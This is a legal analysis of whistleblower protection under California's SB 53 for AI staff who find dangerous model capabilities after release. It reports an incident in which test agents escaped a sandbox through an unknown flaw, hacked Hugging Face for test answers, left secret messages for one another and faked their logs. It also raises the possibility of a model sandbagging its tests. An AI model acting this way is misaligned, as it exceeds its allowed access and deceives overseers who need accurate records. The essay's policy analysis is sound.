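# Whistleblower protection for staff who know of undisclosed dangerous AI capabilities

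## Dangerous capabilities that surface after release, and how whistleblower law works

Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish workers for reporting wrongdoing or danger. Legislators have recently begun to write such laws for the few companies that build frontier models, the largest and most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety plan, called a frontier AI framework. All frontier developers must report certain incidents to the state and may not retaliate against employees who make certain reports about dangers or breaches of the Act.

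An undisclosed dangerous capability, as used here, is a model's ability to cause serious harm, or to help someone cause it, that the developer found after release and did not report outside the company. Incident-reporting laws mostly apply only after harm has occurred, so if the capability has not yet caused any, the company may not have to report it as an incident. The authorities may then hear about it only if an employee tells them, which raises the question of whether the law protects that employee.

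### How a developer can find out late

Developers train a model on a very large body of data, without specifying each of its abilities, and then run tests to learn what it can do. A failed test proves only that the model failed under that test's conditions, so pre-release results are better read as the minimum the model can do than as a full measure of its abilities.

After release, a model may prove more capable than earlier tests showed, for several reasons. Prompting matters because a model that fails a question put plainly may answer it when the tester supplies worked examples, has it reason in stages, or lets it try fifty times and keeps the best attempt. Connecting the model to a search engine, a programming environment or specialist software may let it manage tasks it could not do alone. Fine-tuning, a short round of further training on chosen examples, can add a skill, or can remove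 the habit of refusing and expose knowledge that the refusals had hidden. Testers can also improve the tests by writing harder questions, spending more on each run, or switching off the safety filters that surround the commercial product.

The nearest documented example, described in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), comes from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. Its researchers used agents (models that work through many steps with tools) built on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a powerful unreleased model. They turned off the classifiers that normally block high-risk cyber activity and confined the agents to a sandbox, a computing environment without internet access. The agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for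 AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. OpenAI's staff learned that the agents could carry out cyberattacks outside the sandbox.

The incident is not a perfect match for an undisclosed capability that surfaces after release. Arnold and Llerena single out only the second model as unreleased, yet describe the systems as a whole as not yet available to the public, so this was not clearly a discovery about a product already on sale. OpenAI also disclosed what had happened. According to KQED, the victim, Hugging Face, detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. When a capability has hurt nobody, only people inside the company or working for it are left to notice.

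### The running case

In a hypothetical case, a large frontier developer in California has a framework that sets a threshold for a model's ability to help with biological weapons. The company tests a new model before release and publishes a report that puts it below the threshold. Months after release, an employee on the safety team runs a better assessment and finds that the model exceeds the threshold. She tells her managers. They tell no one, the model stays on sale, and no harm follows. The first assessment was an honest mistake, in that nobody lied in the report when it was published and the model did nothing to hide its ability.

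The facts can change in three ways, and each change puts pressure on a different part of the law.

In the contractor variant, an outside contractor makes the finding. Frontier companies frequently rely on contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. But California's protections cover only employees. The enacted text uses only the word "employee", although the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the Act as protecting "employees or contractors". Meanwhile, California is giving outsiders a larger role. In September 2026, Newsom signed laws that set up a framework for independent AI audits and a state registry of auditors, as CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reported.

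In the engineer variant, an employee with no safety duties discovers the ability, perhaps while building a product on top of the model. SB 53 reserves some of its protections for "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and this engineer probably isn't one.

In the cyber variant, a safety employee again makes the finding, but the capability is helping with cyberattacks that people direct. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers a cyberattack by a model acting without meaningful human oversight. The Institute for Law & AI reads the definition as excluding attacks that a human directs, however large.

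### Which companies SB 53 covers

The running case simply stipulates a large frontier developer. In practice it is surprisingly hard to say who is one.

Under SB 53, a frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A large frontier developer is one whose gross revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. An earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). Steptoe, a law firm, thinks affiliates may include major investors, which could matter a good deal for a young company with rich backers. But the Act defines an affiliate by control, so an investor with a large stake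 and no control would not seem to count.

Published counts of the developers covered by California's SB 53 disagree. The Institute for Law & AI found that, as of 26 January 2026, the only publicly known frontier developers were OpenAI and xAI, and that only OpenAI qualified as large. Three days later, *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the evaluation nonprofit METR, listed OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI as companies governed by Californian and EU rules, but it grouped the two bodies of law together, so it doesn't settle which companies California's law covers. Brookings estimated that SB 53 covered five to eight companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, but stated in the same passage that no current model met the computing threshold. These statements contradict each other, because a company has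 to meet that threshold before its revenue matters. The Institute's count is more careful, but it includes only publicly known developers, and developers rarely publish how much computing power a training run used.

OpenAI is the clearest case under SB 53. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused it of violating the law, and the Attorney General's office responded with a general commitment to enforce state law (Fortune, 2026). The position of other companies is less clear. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that oversees the law, told a hearing on 10 August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to Mission Local. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, still listed which companies should be subject to such rules among California's early implementation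 choices.

The January count is probably out of date. The Act covers a company as soon as it begins a large enough training run, and developers have released many stronger models since then. But SB 53 creates no public register, and no official count appears to have replaced the Institute's. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027, and the Legislature has told it to aim for definitions that people outside the company can verify. For now, outsiders can't easily check whether a company meets the definitions, so an employee who has seen the training records may know better than any regulator whether hers does.

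### Why a capability that has hurt nobody is not an incident

SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Act recognises four types of incident, each compared with the running case below.

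- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output), modifies them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results. In the running case nobody has touched the weights without permission, and nobody has died or suffered an injury.
- Harm results from the materialization of a catastrophic risk, which is roughly a foreseeable risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage from a single event of a listed kind. The running case may well contain such a risk. It contains no harm, and a risk that has not materialized does not qualify.
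- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury. A model that gives a user the help the user requested has not escaped anyone's control, however dangerous the help, and again there is no injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This category requires no harm. It does require deception by the model, and in the running case the only people keeping a secret are the managers.

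The whistleblower part of the Act repeats these definitions with small changes. The most visible change, which makes no difference here, is that interference with the weights also counts there when it causes loss of property.

If the safety employee found that the model had strategically underperformed in its pre-release tests, there would at least be an argument that the deception category applied. The running case therefore assumes that the tests missed the capability without any deception by the model.

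The Hugging Face break-in is the best test so far of what the deception category covers, and it seems to fall outside it. Arnold and Llerena went through the elements in July 2026 and concluded that the duty to report was uncertain, and arguably absent. They thought that the agents might have deceived OpenAI, although public reports did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing, and that the evaluation was arguably not designed to elicit this behaviour, since its purpose was to measure offensive skill on a set task. The hardest element to satisfy was materially increased catastrophic risk, because the monetary harm was limited and there was no physical injury.

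At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said more bluntly that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. METR's investigation, published later that month, found that agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. Those findings make the deception element look stronger than it did in July, but they do less to support the element of catastrophic risk. The Attorney General has also opened an investigation, so the official view may change. Still, if a real break-in at another company is at best a borderline fit for the definition, a test result in a safety team's files is well outside it.

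The result fits oddly with the Legislature's stated purpose. In SB 53's opening findings, legislators wrote that timely incident reports would let the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public, but the definitions they adopted do not require a report when such a capability emerges. The state's public reporting channel does not solve this problem either. Anyone can submit a critical safety incident through the portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, but the report must explain why the event qualifies as one, and the safety employee in the running case would have no good explanation to give.

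Other jurisdictions offer little help on this point. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition of a critical safety incident, according to Arnold and Llerena. The European Union's AI Act has a separate reporting category, the "serious incident", which also depends on harm. According to Kodama and Chen, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets deadlines for reporting serious disruption to critical infrastructure, serious cybersecurity breaches, deaths, and serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

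Even the main proposed reform would not cover the running case. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, now wanted it tougher. The company's proposal, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, would require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That requirement closely fits the Hugging Face hack but does not cover a released model that gives dangerous help to anyone who knows how to ask.

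The discussion above concerns only the duty to report incidents. The managers' silence might breach a different duty, under SB 53 or another law, and whether it does matters a great deal to the employee.

### The four questions every whistleblower law answers

Whistleblower laws differ, but each has to settle who may report (personal scope), what they may report (material scope), to whom (channels), and what they can obtain if the employer retaliates (remedies). A worker needs a favourable answer to all four. Even a well-informed report earns no protection if the law does not cover the person who made it, or if she sent it to the wrong place.

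California addresses them with two overlapping statutes. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, the older one, applies to employees in every industry. Section 1107.1, which SB 53 added, applies to frontier developers and their covered employees. In the contractor variant, the person does not qualify as a whistleblower under either section unless a court accepts that a long-term, full-time contractor is really an employee. In the engineer variant, the person qualifies under section 1102.5 but probably not under section 1107.1. In the cyber variant, the person qualifies, but it is harder to show that the law covers what she wants to report.

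Even the safety employee's protection depends on where she reports. Section 1107.1 covers reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with power to investigate or correct the problem. It does not list the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. The Institute for Law & AI finds this separation unusual, though it notes that an employee may report a violation of law to that office under the older statute, because it is a government agency. Neither section explicitly protects her if she posts her finding online instead.

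An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages and an injunction. The state can also fine the employer, but the Institute puts the maximum at $10,000 per violation, which is negligible for a company with revenue above $500 million. Most of the deterrence therefore has to come from the lawsuit.

### Reporting a violation and reporting a danger

What a law allows people to report matters most for the running case, and here there are two basic designs.

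Violation-based protection covers a person who reports what she reasonably believes to be a breach of law. Section 1102.5, for example, requires the employee to have reasonable cause to believe that her information discloses a violation of a statute, rule or regulation. Because everyone can check the report against a written law, an employee can look up the duty, a lawyer can advise on it, and an employer knows roughly which disclosures it has to tolerate. However, the protection covers only breaches of existing law. The Institute for Law & AI points out that novel AI risks often involve no clear violation, because no rule against them has been written yet.

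Danger-based protection covers a person who reports a serious danger, whether or not anyone has broken a law. SB 53 added a form of it to California law. Covered employees may report that their employer is creating a "specific and substantial danger" to people's health or safety, if the danger stems from a catastrophic risk. (They may also report violations of the Act, so section 1107.1 contains both designs.) The California Governor's Office (2025) summarised this as protecting whistleblowers who disclose "significant health and safety risks", which sounds much broader than the text. Under danger-based protection, an employee need not identify a broken rule, but must judge how likely and how large a harm is, often when it has never happened before. The Institute worries that the difficulty of this judgment will deter people from reporting at all.

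What the safety employee has to establish depends on the design of the law. On the violation-based route, she must identify a law that her managers' silence appears to break. She can't rely on a duty to report incidents, because no incident occurred. On the danger-based route, she can base her report on the model itself, provided that its capabilities are dangerous enough and of a kind the law covers. Both routes require reasonable cause to believe. If a later assessment shows that her test was flawed and the model never exceeded the threshold, she is still protected as long as her belief was reasonable when she reported it.

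## The view that California protects safety staff even when no incident has occurred

The danger-based route leads to the simplest argument in the safety employee's favour: California already protects her, and the absence of any injury makes no difference. The provision she would rely on is section 1107.1(a)(1) of the Labor Code, which the legal reference site FindLaw reproduces. It forbids a frontier developer to retaliate against a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that her information discloses a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. The danger must come from the developer's activities and result from a catastrophic risk. (As a member of the safety team, she should count as a covered employee.)

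The provision does not require an incident, an injury or a broken rule. A risk can exist even if no harm ever follows. The structure of the section supports this reading. Paragraph (1) covers dangers, paragraph (2) covers violations of SB 53, and a report needs to fit only one. If a danger counted only when the company had also violated SB 53, paragraph (1) would add nothing to paragraph (2).

On this view, the employee made a protected report when she told her managers, because the section permits reports to a person with authority over her. A call to the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline would be another protected report. The section also bars contracts that prevent such reports, so a confidentiality agreement would not remove her protection.

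### What legislators wanted the protection to do

The bill's history mostly supports this reading, because protection that began only after an incident would not do what committee staff and the bill's supporters wanted. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an early draft, warned that without protected channels for insiders, companies might face fewer checks on irresponsible development "until after harm has occurred". The bill's sponsors, the advocacy groups Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, told the committee that researchers and engineers would probably be the first to know if a product posed a significant risk to public safety. By September, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), a coalition that included Secure AI Project said the bill lets employees report "evidence of catastrophic risks as well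 as violations" of the Act.

That early draft, from March 2025, already covered more than violations. An expert group that Newsom had convened in 2024, after he vetoed a more demanding bill, further supported this approach in its final report in June 2025. The group observed that a company could release a model without following its own safety policy, clearly create a risk, and still break no law. It suggested that policymakers consider protecting a broader range of reports. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written days before the bill passed, confirms that the bill took this advice into account and lists the latest amendments. Legislators had narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to events that actually result in harm, but they did not add that requirement to the whistleblower provision, which still depended on risk.

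Two of the Act's opening findings give her some support. In finding (j) of AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the Act in an archive of AI laws, legislators expressed concern that advanced systems could have "capabilities that pose catastrophic risks", and they specifically mentioned biological attacks. In finding (h), they called whistleblower protections a key instrument for transparency. The Act also directs courts to construe it liberally in light of its purposes. Finding (m) helps her less because its passage about emerging capabilities that "may pose a threat to the public" concerns only companies' incident reports.

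An employer could use the same history to argue that legislators decided a capability is not enough by itself. An earlier version of the bill defined "dangerous capabilities" separately, and the September amendments folded that definition into "catastrophic risk". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed this change among those that narrowed the bill. However, its staff also explained that each kind of model conduct in the final definition "represents a capability" that previously required expert-level knowledge. So a capability still matters, provided that it comes with a real risk.

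A more serious difficulty is that the early draft protected any report that a developer's activities posed a "critical risk", as it was then termed, while the enacted text also requires a specific and substantial danger. The history is therefore good evidence that an employee need not wait for harm, but little evidence of how great or definite the danger must be.

At least one opponent also thought the bill covered capabilities that nobody had yet used. Chamber of Progress, an industry association, complained in its letter to the Senate that companies might be investigated over assumptions about "what a model might enable rather than what it has demonstrably done". This is weak evidence, because opponents have an incentive to read a bill broadly and the letter quotes wording that was dropped before the bill became the Act.

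The Institute for Law & AI disagrees in part. It accepts that covered employees may report catastrophic risks but claims that SB 53 does not protect people who warn, even internally, of the *risk* of critical safety incidents. The statute's text does not support so broad a claim, because one of the four types of critical safety incident is harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes. Someone who warns that such an incident may happen is reporting a catastrophic risk, and section 1107.1 covers that report whether it goes to a manager or to the Attorney General.

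The claim does hold for smaller dangers. Suppose an employee warns that an intruder could tamper with a model's weights and that ten people might be injured as a result. That would be a critical safety incident, which has no minimum number of victims, but ten injuries are too few to make it a catastrophic risk. She would be protected only if she found a violation to report.

### The definition, element by element

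Section 1107 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a foundation model will materially contribute to harm above a fixed size. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of several listed things. A reported risk that lacks any of these elements does not meet the definition.

The developer's activities are the easiest element to meet. The definition covers developing, storing, using and deploying a model, and in the running case the company is still selling one. If the company withdrew the model but kept it on its servers, it would still meet this element, because storage counts. The whistleblower chapter also refers to foundation models in general, while the Act's transparency rules cover only frontier models, those above the computing threshold. An employee of a frontier developer can therefore report a danger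 from one of its smaller models.

The employee can cite the company's own framework as evidence that the risk was foreseeable. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to describe the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model has capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk". The model in the running case has crossed one of them. Because the company published that threshold, it can hardly claim that the risk from crossing it was unforeseeable.

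Materiality is harder to establish, because a capability that "could pose" a catastrophic risk does not necessarily create a material one. A cautious company may set its threshold well short of real danger to allow time to add safeguards. The managers could argue that the remaining risk was immaterial if they had quietly installed filters that blocked nearly every request about pathogens, but not if they had left the model unchanged.

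The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. A biological weapon could easily cause that. Serious injuries count as well as deaths, although the Institute for Law & AI refers to a "more-than-fifty-death threshold", and the model only has to contribute materially to the harm. Falls in share value do not count as property loss, so an employee cannot reach $1 billion by including the effect of the news on her employer's stock.

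The draft that the Senate Judiciary Committee analysed in April 2025 did not require the harm to come from a single incident. The Institute for Law & AI objects that, under this requirement, staff could not report a catastrophic risk if a model might threaten hundreds of lives through separate channels and at different times. The wording does seem to have that effect, since a model that helped fifty people commit fifty small poisonings would probably fall outside the definition. The running case is easier. If one person releases a pathogen and it spreads, a court would probably treat the release as one incident, because the deaths have a common origin even if they occur over many months. The employee should therefore describe a particular attack that the model makes possible, and not just add up all the harm it might do over its lifetime.

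In the running case, the relevant conduct listed in the Act is "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The Act does not define "expert-level". It could mean help as good as an expert would give, or help that lets a novice do what previously only an expert could. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave the example of a model that guides a user through making a previously unknown pathogen, which would satisfy either meaning. A company's framework may set a lower threshold, such as useful help for a beginner with one laboratory step. Crossing that threshold would not prove expert-level assistance, so the employee would have to check what her assessment measured.

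The managers' best defence is probably the exclusion for public information. A risk does not count if it comes from information in the model's output that anyone can find, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model. The exclusion is based on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what search engines and libraries already make possible. The managers could say that all the information the testers got from the model is in published papers.

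That defence works against only some test results. If the assessment consisted of textbook questions, the exclusion may well apply, because the answers are in textbooks. If the model diagnosed why a particular experiment was failing and suggested a correction, the user could not have found that advice elsewhere in a similar form. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made a similar distinction between a search engine, which can direct someone to information about deadly pathogens, and a model, which can combine that information and guide the user. The best evidence would be an assessment that compares people who have the model with people who have only the internet. Showing that a competitor's model gives the same advice would not help the managers, because the exclusion applies only to sources other than foundation models.

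The definition also excludes harm from the model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. It excludes risks from lawful federal government activity too. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, criticises the government exclusion, citing the atomic tests in Nevada, which were lawful but killed people. This exclusion would matter in the running case if the danger came from a federal agency's own use of the model, but it comes from sales to the public.

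### A number for severity and none for probability

The definition specifies how severe the harm must be but gives no figure for its likelihood. Suppose an employee estimates that, over the coming year, Model A has a 1 in 1,000 chance of materially helping with a biological attack that kills or seriously injures 5,000 people, and Model B has a 90% chance of materially helping with a chemical attack that kills or seriously injures exactly 50.

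The expected number of victims is 0.001 × 5,000 = 5 for model A and 0.9 × 50 = 45 for model B. Model B has nine times as many expected victims and is very likely to hurt people, but its risk is not catastrophic under the Act because the threshold is more than 50 people. Model A's risk is catastrophic if a 1 in 1,000 chance is "material".

If model A's chance of an attack were one in a million, the expected number of victims would fall to 0.005, but the severity would stay at 5,000 victims and still meet the severity threshold. At some low enough probability, the risk presumably stops being material or the danger stops being substantial, but the Act does not define that point. A company therefore cannot defeat a report merely by showing that an attack is improbable, but an employee cannot know in advance how low the probability can be before a report is no longer protected.

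The Institute for Law & AI expects this uncertainty to deter people from reporting. Luskin adds that companies tend to litigate this sort of qualifying phrase. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations also objected to the vagueness, telling legislators that the danger test was inherently subjective and that researchers often disagree about what counts as risky. They wanted the law to protect only reports of illegal conduct, so that companies would know which reports it covered.

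The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the risk is foreseeable and material and that the harm could pass the law's threshold. She does not have to calculate the probability or be right about it, so part of the critics' worry rests on a misunderstanding of the text. There is little doubt about the severity of a biological weapon, and she can also point to the company's own framework, which treats the ability as dangerous enough to need a threshold. An employee who discovers an ability that the framework never considered lacks that support and could be considerably deterred from reporting it. Whether the law's threshold should be lower, as it would be under the federal bill, is a separate question from whether the running case meets it.

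### When people direct the cyberattack

Under the definition, the cyber variant covers only attacks that the model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The Institute for Law & AI reads this as excluding every attack that a human directs.

The drafting history supports the Institute. The version before the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2025 listed cyberattacks without conditions and applied a condition about limited human intervention only to other crimes committed by a model. Legislators later applied a stricter condition to both, so they are unlikely to have left out human-led attacks by accident.

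But the Institute's reading may be too strict for a model that needs only an instruction, because a person can direct an attack without overseeing it. Someone might order an attack in one sentence and leave the model to find a flaw, write the code and break in. In explaining the definition, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote of models that can operate with "minimal or no human prompting", which suggests that a prompt alone does not amount to meaningful oversight. The agents in the Hugging Face break-in showed that models can carry out a real intrusion without people guiding each step.

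A model that writes malicious code for a hacker, who then runs the operation himself, is much further from meeting the definition. The employee in the cyber variant has found only this sort of help, so section 1107.1(a)(1) probably does not protect her report. She would have a stronger claim to protection if she tested the model and found that it could complete an attack alone.

She would also need a plausible scenario in which a single attack kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. An attack on a hospital network or a power grid might qualify. Data theft is less certain to qualify because the transparency part of SB 53 defines property to include intangible property, but the whistleblower chapter does not repeat that definition.

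### Whether an unused capability is specific enough

Even if the running case involves a catastrophic risk, the employee has to show a "specific and substantial" danger. The Act defines neither word, and section 1107.1 has been in force only since January 2026. The closest guidance comes from the federal Whistleblower Protection Act, which protects federal employees who reveal what they reasonably believe to be "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety".

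The Federal Circuit ruled on that phrase in a well-known case, *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010). In 2003 Teresa Chambers, chief of the United States Park Police, told a *Washington Post* reporter and a congressional staff member that her force had too little money and too few officers, and that this put the public at risk. The Interior Department put her on leave within days of the article and dismissed her the following year.

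The first issue in dispute was whether Chambers had only disagreed with a policy. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, had reasoned that her statements were not protected because reasonable people could differ about police budgets. In 2008 the court rejected that reasoning. According to an excerpt published by The Employment Law Group, a law firm, the judges accepted that Chambers had disagreed with a policy decision but thought she might also have disclosed a danger resulting from it.

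In 2010 the court judged whether a danger was substantial and specific mainly by how likely the harm was, when it might occur, and how serious its consequences would be. It held that one of Chambers's statements qualified. She had said that traffic accidents had increased on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway, which often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four. The judges did not consider this statement "vague or speculative", because she had identified a serious harm and its cause, and the harm had already happened. They also held that her expertise in public safety helped show that her belief was reasonable.

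Chambers had also told the reporter how much money she had requested for the next year, but the court held that this statement was not protected because the figures did not by themselves reveal any danger. The court sent the case back to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which decided it again in *Teresa C. Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2011). According to Federal News Network's *The unusual case of the Park Police firing* (2011), the Board concluded that the department had wrongly dismissed her, and she returned to her old job that January.

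The ruling on policy disagreements helps the AI employee. Her managers may say that keeping the model on sale was a judgment call on which experts differ, but under the federal approach that would not by itself make her report unprotected. Her expertise would count in her favour, much as Chambers's did. A complaint that the safety team has too few staff, or that managers ignored the team, might still fail as the budget statement did. She should therefore name the model, describe what it did in the assessment, and explain how someone could use the model's help to cause mass casualties.

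The factors give a mixed result. The seriousness of the harm strongly favours the safety employee. Timing also helps her, because customers can already use the model and an attacker would not have to wait for the company to act. Likelihood is harder to show, since an attack would require someone who wants to commit mass murder, gets past any safeguards, obtains the materials and succeeds in the laboratory. The Federal Circuit observed that successful employees had shown either past harm or "detailed circumstances giving rise to a likelihood of impending harm". She can supply detailed circumstances, but she probably cannot show that an attack is likely in any ordinary sense, and a company's lawyers would call her fear speculative.

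The federal rulings do not bind California courts, which would be interpreting a different statute for a different group of workers, but the courts may find them persuasive because the phrases are so similar. The best argument against adopting the federal approach in full is that section 1107.1(a)(1) would then protect very few reports. Attacks and accidents that kill or injure more than 50 people are rare, so an employee could seldom show that one was likely, even though legislators wrote the provision for catastrophic risks. A court that took the Act's purposes seriously would more plausibly let extreme severity make up for a low or unknown probability, and read "specific" as excluding general fears about AI. On that reading, a documented test of a named model, with an identifiable route to harm, should be specific enough even if nobody has yet misused the model. The employee has the better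 argument, although a court could reasonably rule against her.

### Reasonable cause and good faith

SB 53 uses two standards of belief. To claim retaliation under section 1107.1(a), an employee must have had reasonable cause to believe that her information showed a danger or violation covered by the section. This test is objective, so a reasonable person in her position with the same facts would have to reach the same belief. Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, which a covered employee may use if she "believes in good faith" that the information indicates such a danger or violation. Good faith requires only that she honestly holds the belief.

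The difference matters most to someone with less evidence than the employee in the running case. A colleague on the safety team might notice in customer logs that the model gives a few surprisingly good answers about pathogens, but have run no tests. Because his worry is sincere, he may use the internal channel, and the company must then send him monthly updates on its investigation. If his managers work out who he is and demote him, he has a claim under section 1107.1(a) only if those answers gave him reasonable cause. The Institute for Law & AI identified this mismatch, and added that companies can probably identify many anonymous reporters and that the Act does not explicitly forbid them to try.

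Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who gave free legal advice to AI staff campaigning for better protection, would have preferred a good-faith standard throughout. He worries that uncertainty about what the law protects will deter employees from coming forward. He argues that a good-faith standard is much simpler for a technical worker to rely on, because she only has to know what she honestly thinks and doesn't have to assess the strength of her evidence as a lawyer or a risk analyst would. Newsom's expert group had also suggested drawing on the idea of good-faith reporting from cybersecurity.

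Luskin makes the related complaint that whistleblowers must show a foreseeable and material risk and more than a good-faith belief, which she calls a departure from standard whistleblower law. The Act does require more than good faith, but requiring a reasonable belief is not unusual. California's general whistleblower statute uses the same words, and federal employees must meet a similar test. The Institute for Law & AI considers the reasonable cause standard favourable to whistleblowers.

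An objective test also has some advantages for the employee. Under a good-faith standard, a company that wants to defeat a claim has a strong reason to attack her motives, by arguing that she resented her manager or wanted a job at a competitor. Under reasonable cause, the argument is mainly about evidence, which a careful employee can preserve. The stricter standard does disadvantage the colleague with the logs, and Lessig's proposal would help him. The proposal would change much less for the employee in the running case, because her assessment put the model over the company's own threshold and judging such results is her job.

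## The view that hiding a capability usually breaks a law staff may report

The safety employee could also report that her company has broken the law, rather than report the danger itself. The argument is that a large developer can't easily hide a dangerous finding for long without doing so. SB 53 requires it to follow its own safety framework and forbids it to mislead people about catastrophic risk. A company that sells a model and talks about it almost daily will probably contradict what its safety team knows at some point.

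If this view is right, an employee who reports a hidden capability doesn't need to argue about how likely an attack is or what "specific and substantial" means. She also gives the authorities something they can act on. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken a law. But the Attorney General can sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million per violation of SB 53's main duties.

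### Who may report a breach

A breach of SB 53 is a breach of state law, so every employee of a frontier developer can report one under section 1102.5. Section 1107.1(a)(2) also gives covered employees overlapping protection. The California Legislature added a sentence to clarify that section 1107.1 does not limit the protection in section 1102.5.

The engineer can therefore report a broken framework promise with the same protection as a member of the safety team, even though she probably has no protection if she reports only a danger.

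Section 1102.5 also gives broader protection than section 1107.1 in some respects. It applies whether or not reporting the information is part of the employee's job, which matters for employees who test models and report the results. Section 1107.1 has no such wording, although a court would find it hard to exclude job-related reports from a section that protects only people with safety duties. Section 1102.5, the older of the two, also covers employees whose employer only suspects that they have made a report or are about to.

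The employment lawyer Smith (2026) explains in *Labor Code § 1102.5, California's Whistleblower Retaliation Law* that the law also protects some refusals. Managers might ask the safety employee to sign a new summary that still puts the model below the threshold. She may refuse if signing would result in a violation of law. But Smith describes an allowance for reasonable mistakes only in the rule on reports, so the employee may have to be right that the summary would be illegal.

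Smith notes that the older section does not override genuine trade-secret protections, and an AI company may well regard its test results as trade secrets. The company could claim that it disciplined the engineer for handing over confidential data, not for accusing it of anything. Section 1107.1 has no such exception, so the safety employee is better protected than the engineer in this respect.

### Breaking a promise in the framework

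Newsom's expert group noticed that a company could ignore its own safety policy without breaking any law. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer that breaks a promise in its framework now violates state law, and staff can report the violation.

The Act lists ten topics that a framework must address. They include the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards the company applies in response to its assessments, and how it reviews those assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. None expressly requires the company to keep testing a model after release, or to tell anyone outside the company if a later test goes badly. So whether the managers in the running case have violated the Act depends largely on what their company chose to write in its framework.

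Three hypothetical developers make the same late discovery. Company A has promised in its framework to reassess released models every six months and to add stronger safeguards within 30 days if one exceeds a threshold. If its managers add none within 30 days, the company violates SB 53 by failing to act. If they had added the safeguards on time but kept the finding secret, the company would have kept this particular promise.

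In its framework, Company B says only that it will not deploy a model above the threshold without those safeguards. Its managers would argue that they decided to deploy the model months ago, on the best evidence they had. The employee can reply that the Act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, which the company still does every day. But the Act also refers to "the decision to deploy", which suggests a single event, and Company B's framework may use "deploy" in its own way. A court could go either way, but her reading is reasonable, and she needs only a reasonable belief.

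Under its framework, Company C "may reassess released models where appropriate". This wording does not commit the managers to reassessing anything, so they have broken no promise. Section 1102.5 probably does not protect an employee who complains that they should have used their discretion differently. Writing for the California Supreme Court in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc*, Justice Liu (2023) explained that the section excludes reports that involve only disagreements over discretionary decisions or policy choices.

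The managers might instead change the framework, for instance by raising the threshold until the model falls below it again. If the change is material, they must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, and keeping it secret would be a new violation. Changing the framework openly would be lawful, but it would show outsiders that something had happened and would not undo a breach Company A had already committed.

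The framework can also help the employee in the cyber variant. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk probably leaves out a model that helps a human hacker, but a company may still have set a threshold for that ability in its framework. If it ignores the threshold, she can argue that it has broken the Act's requirement to follow its framework. The company would answer that the Act defines a framework as protocols for managing catastrophic risks, so any promise about ordinary hacking is voluntary. Both readings are plausible, so hers is again a reasonable basis for a report.

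### False statements, and old ones left online

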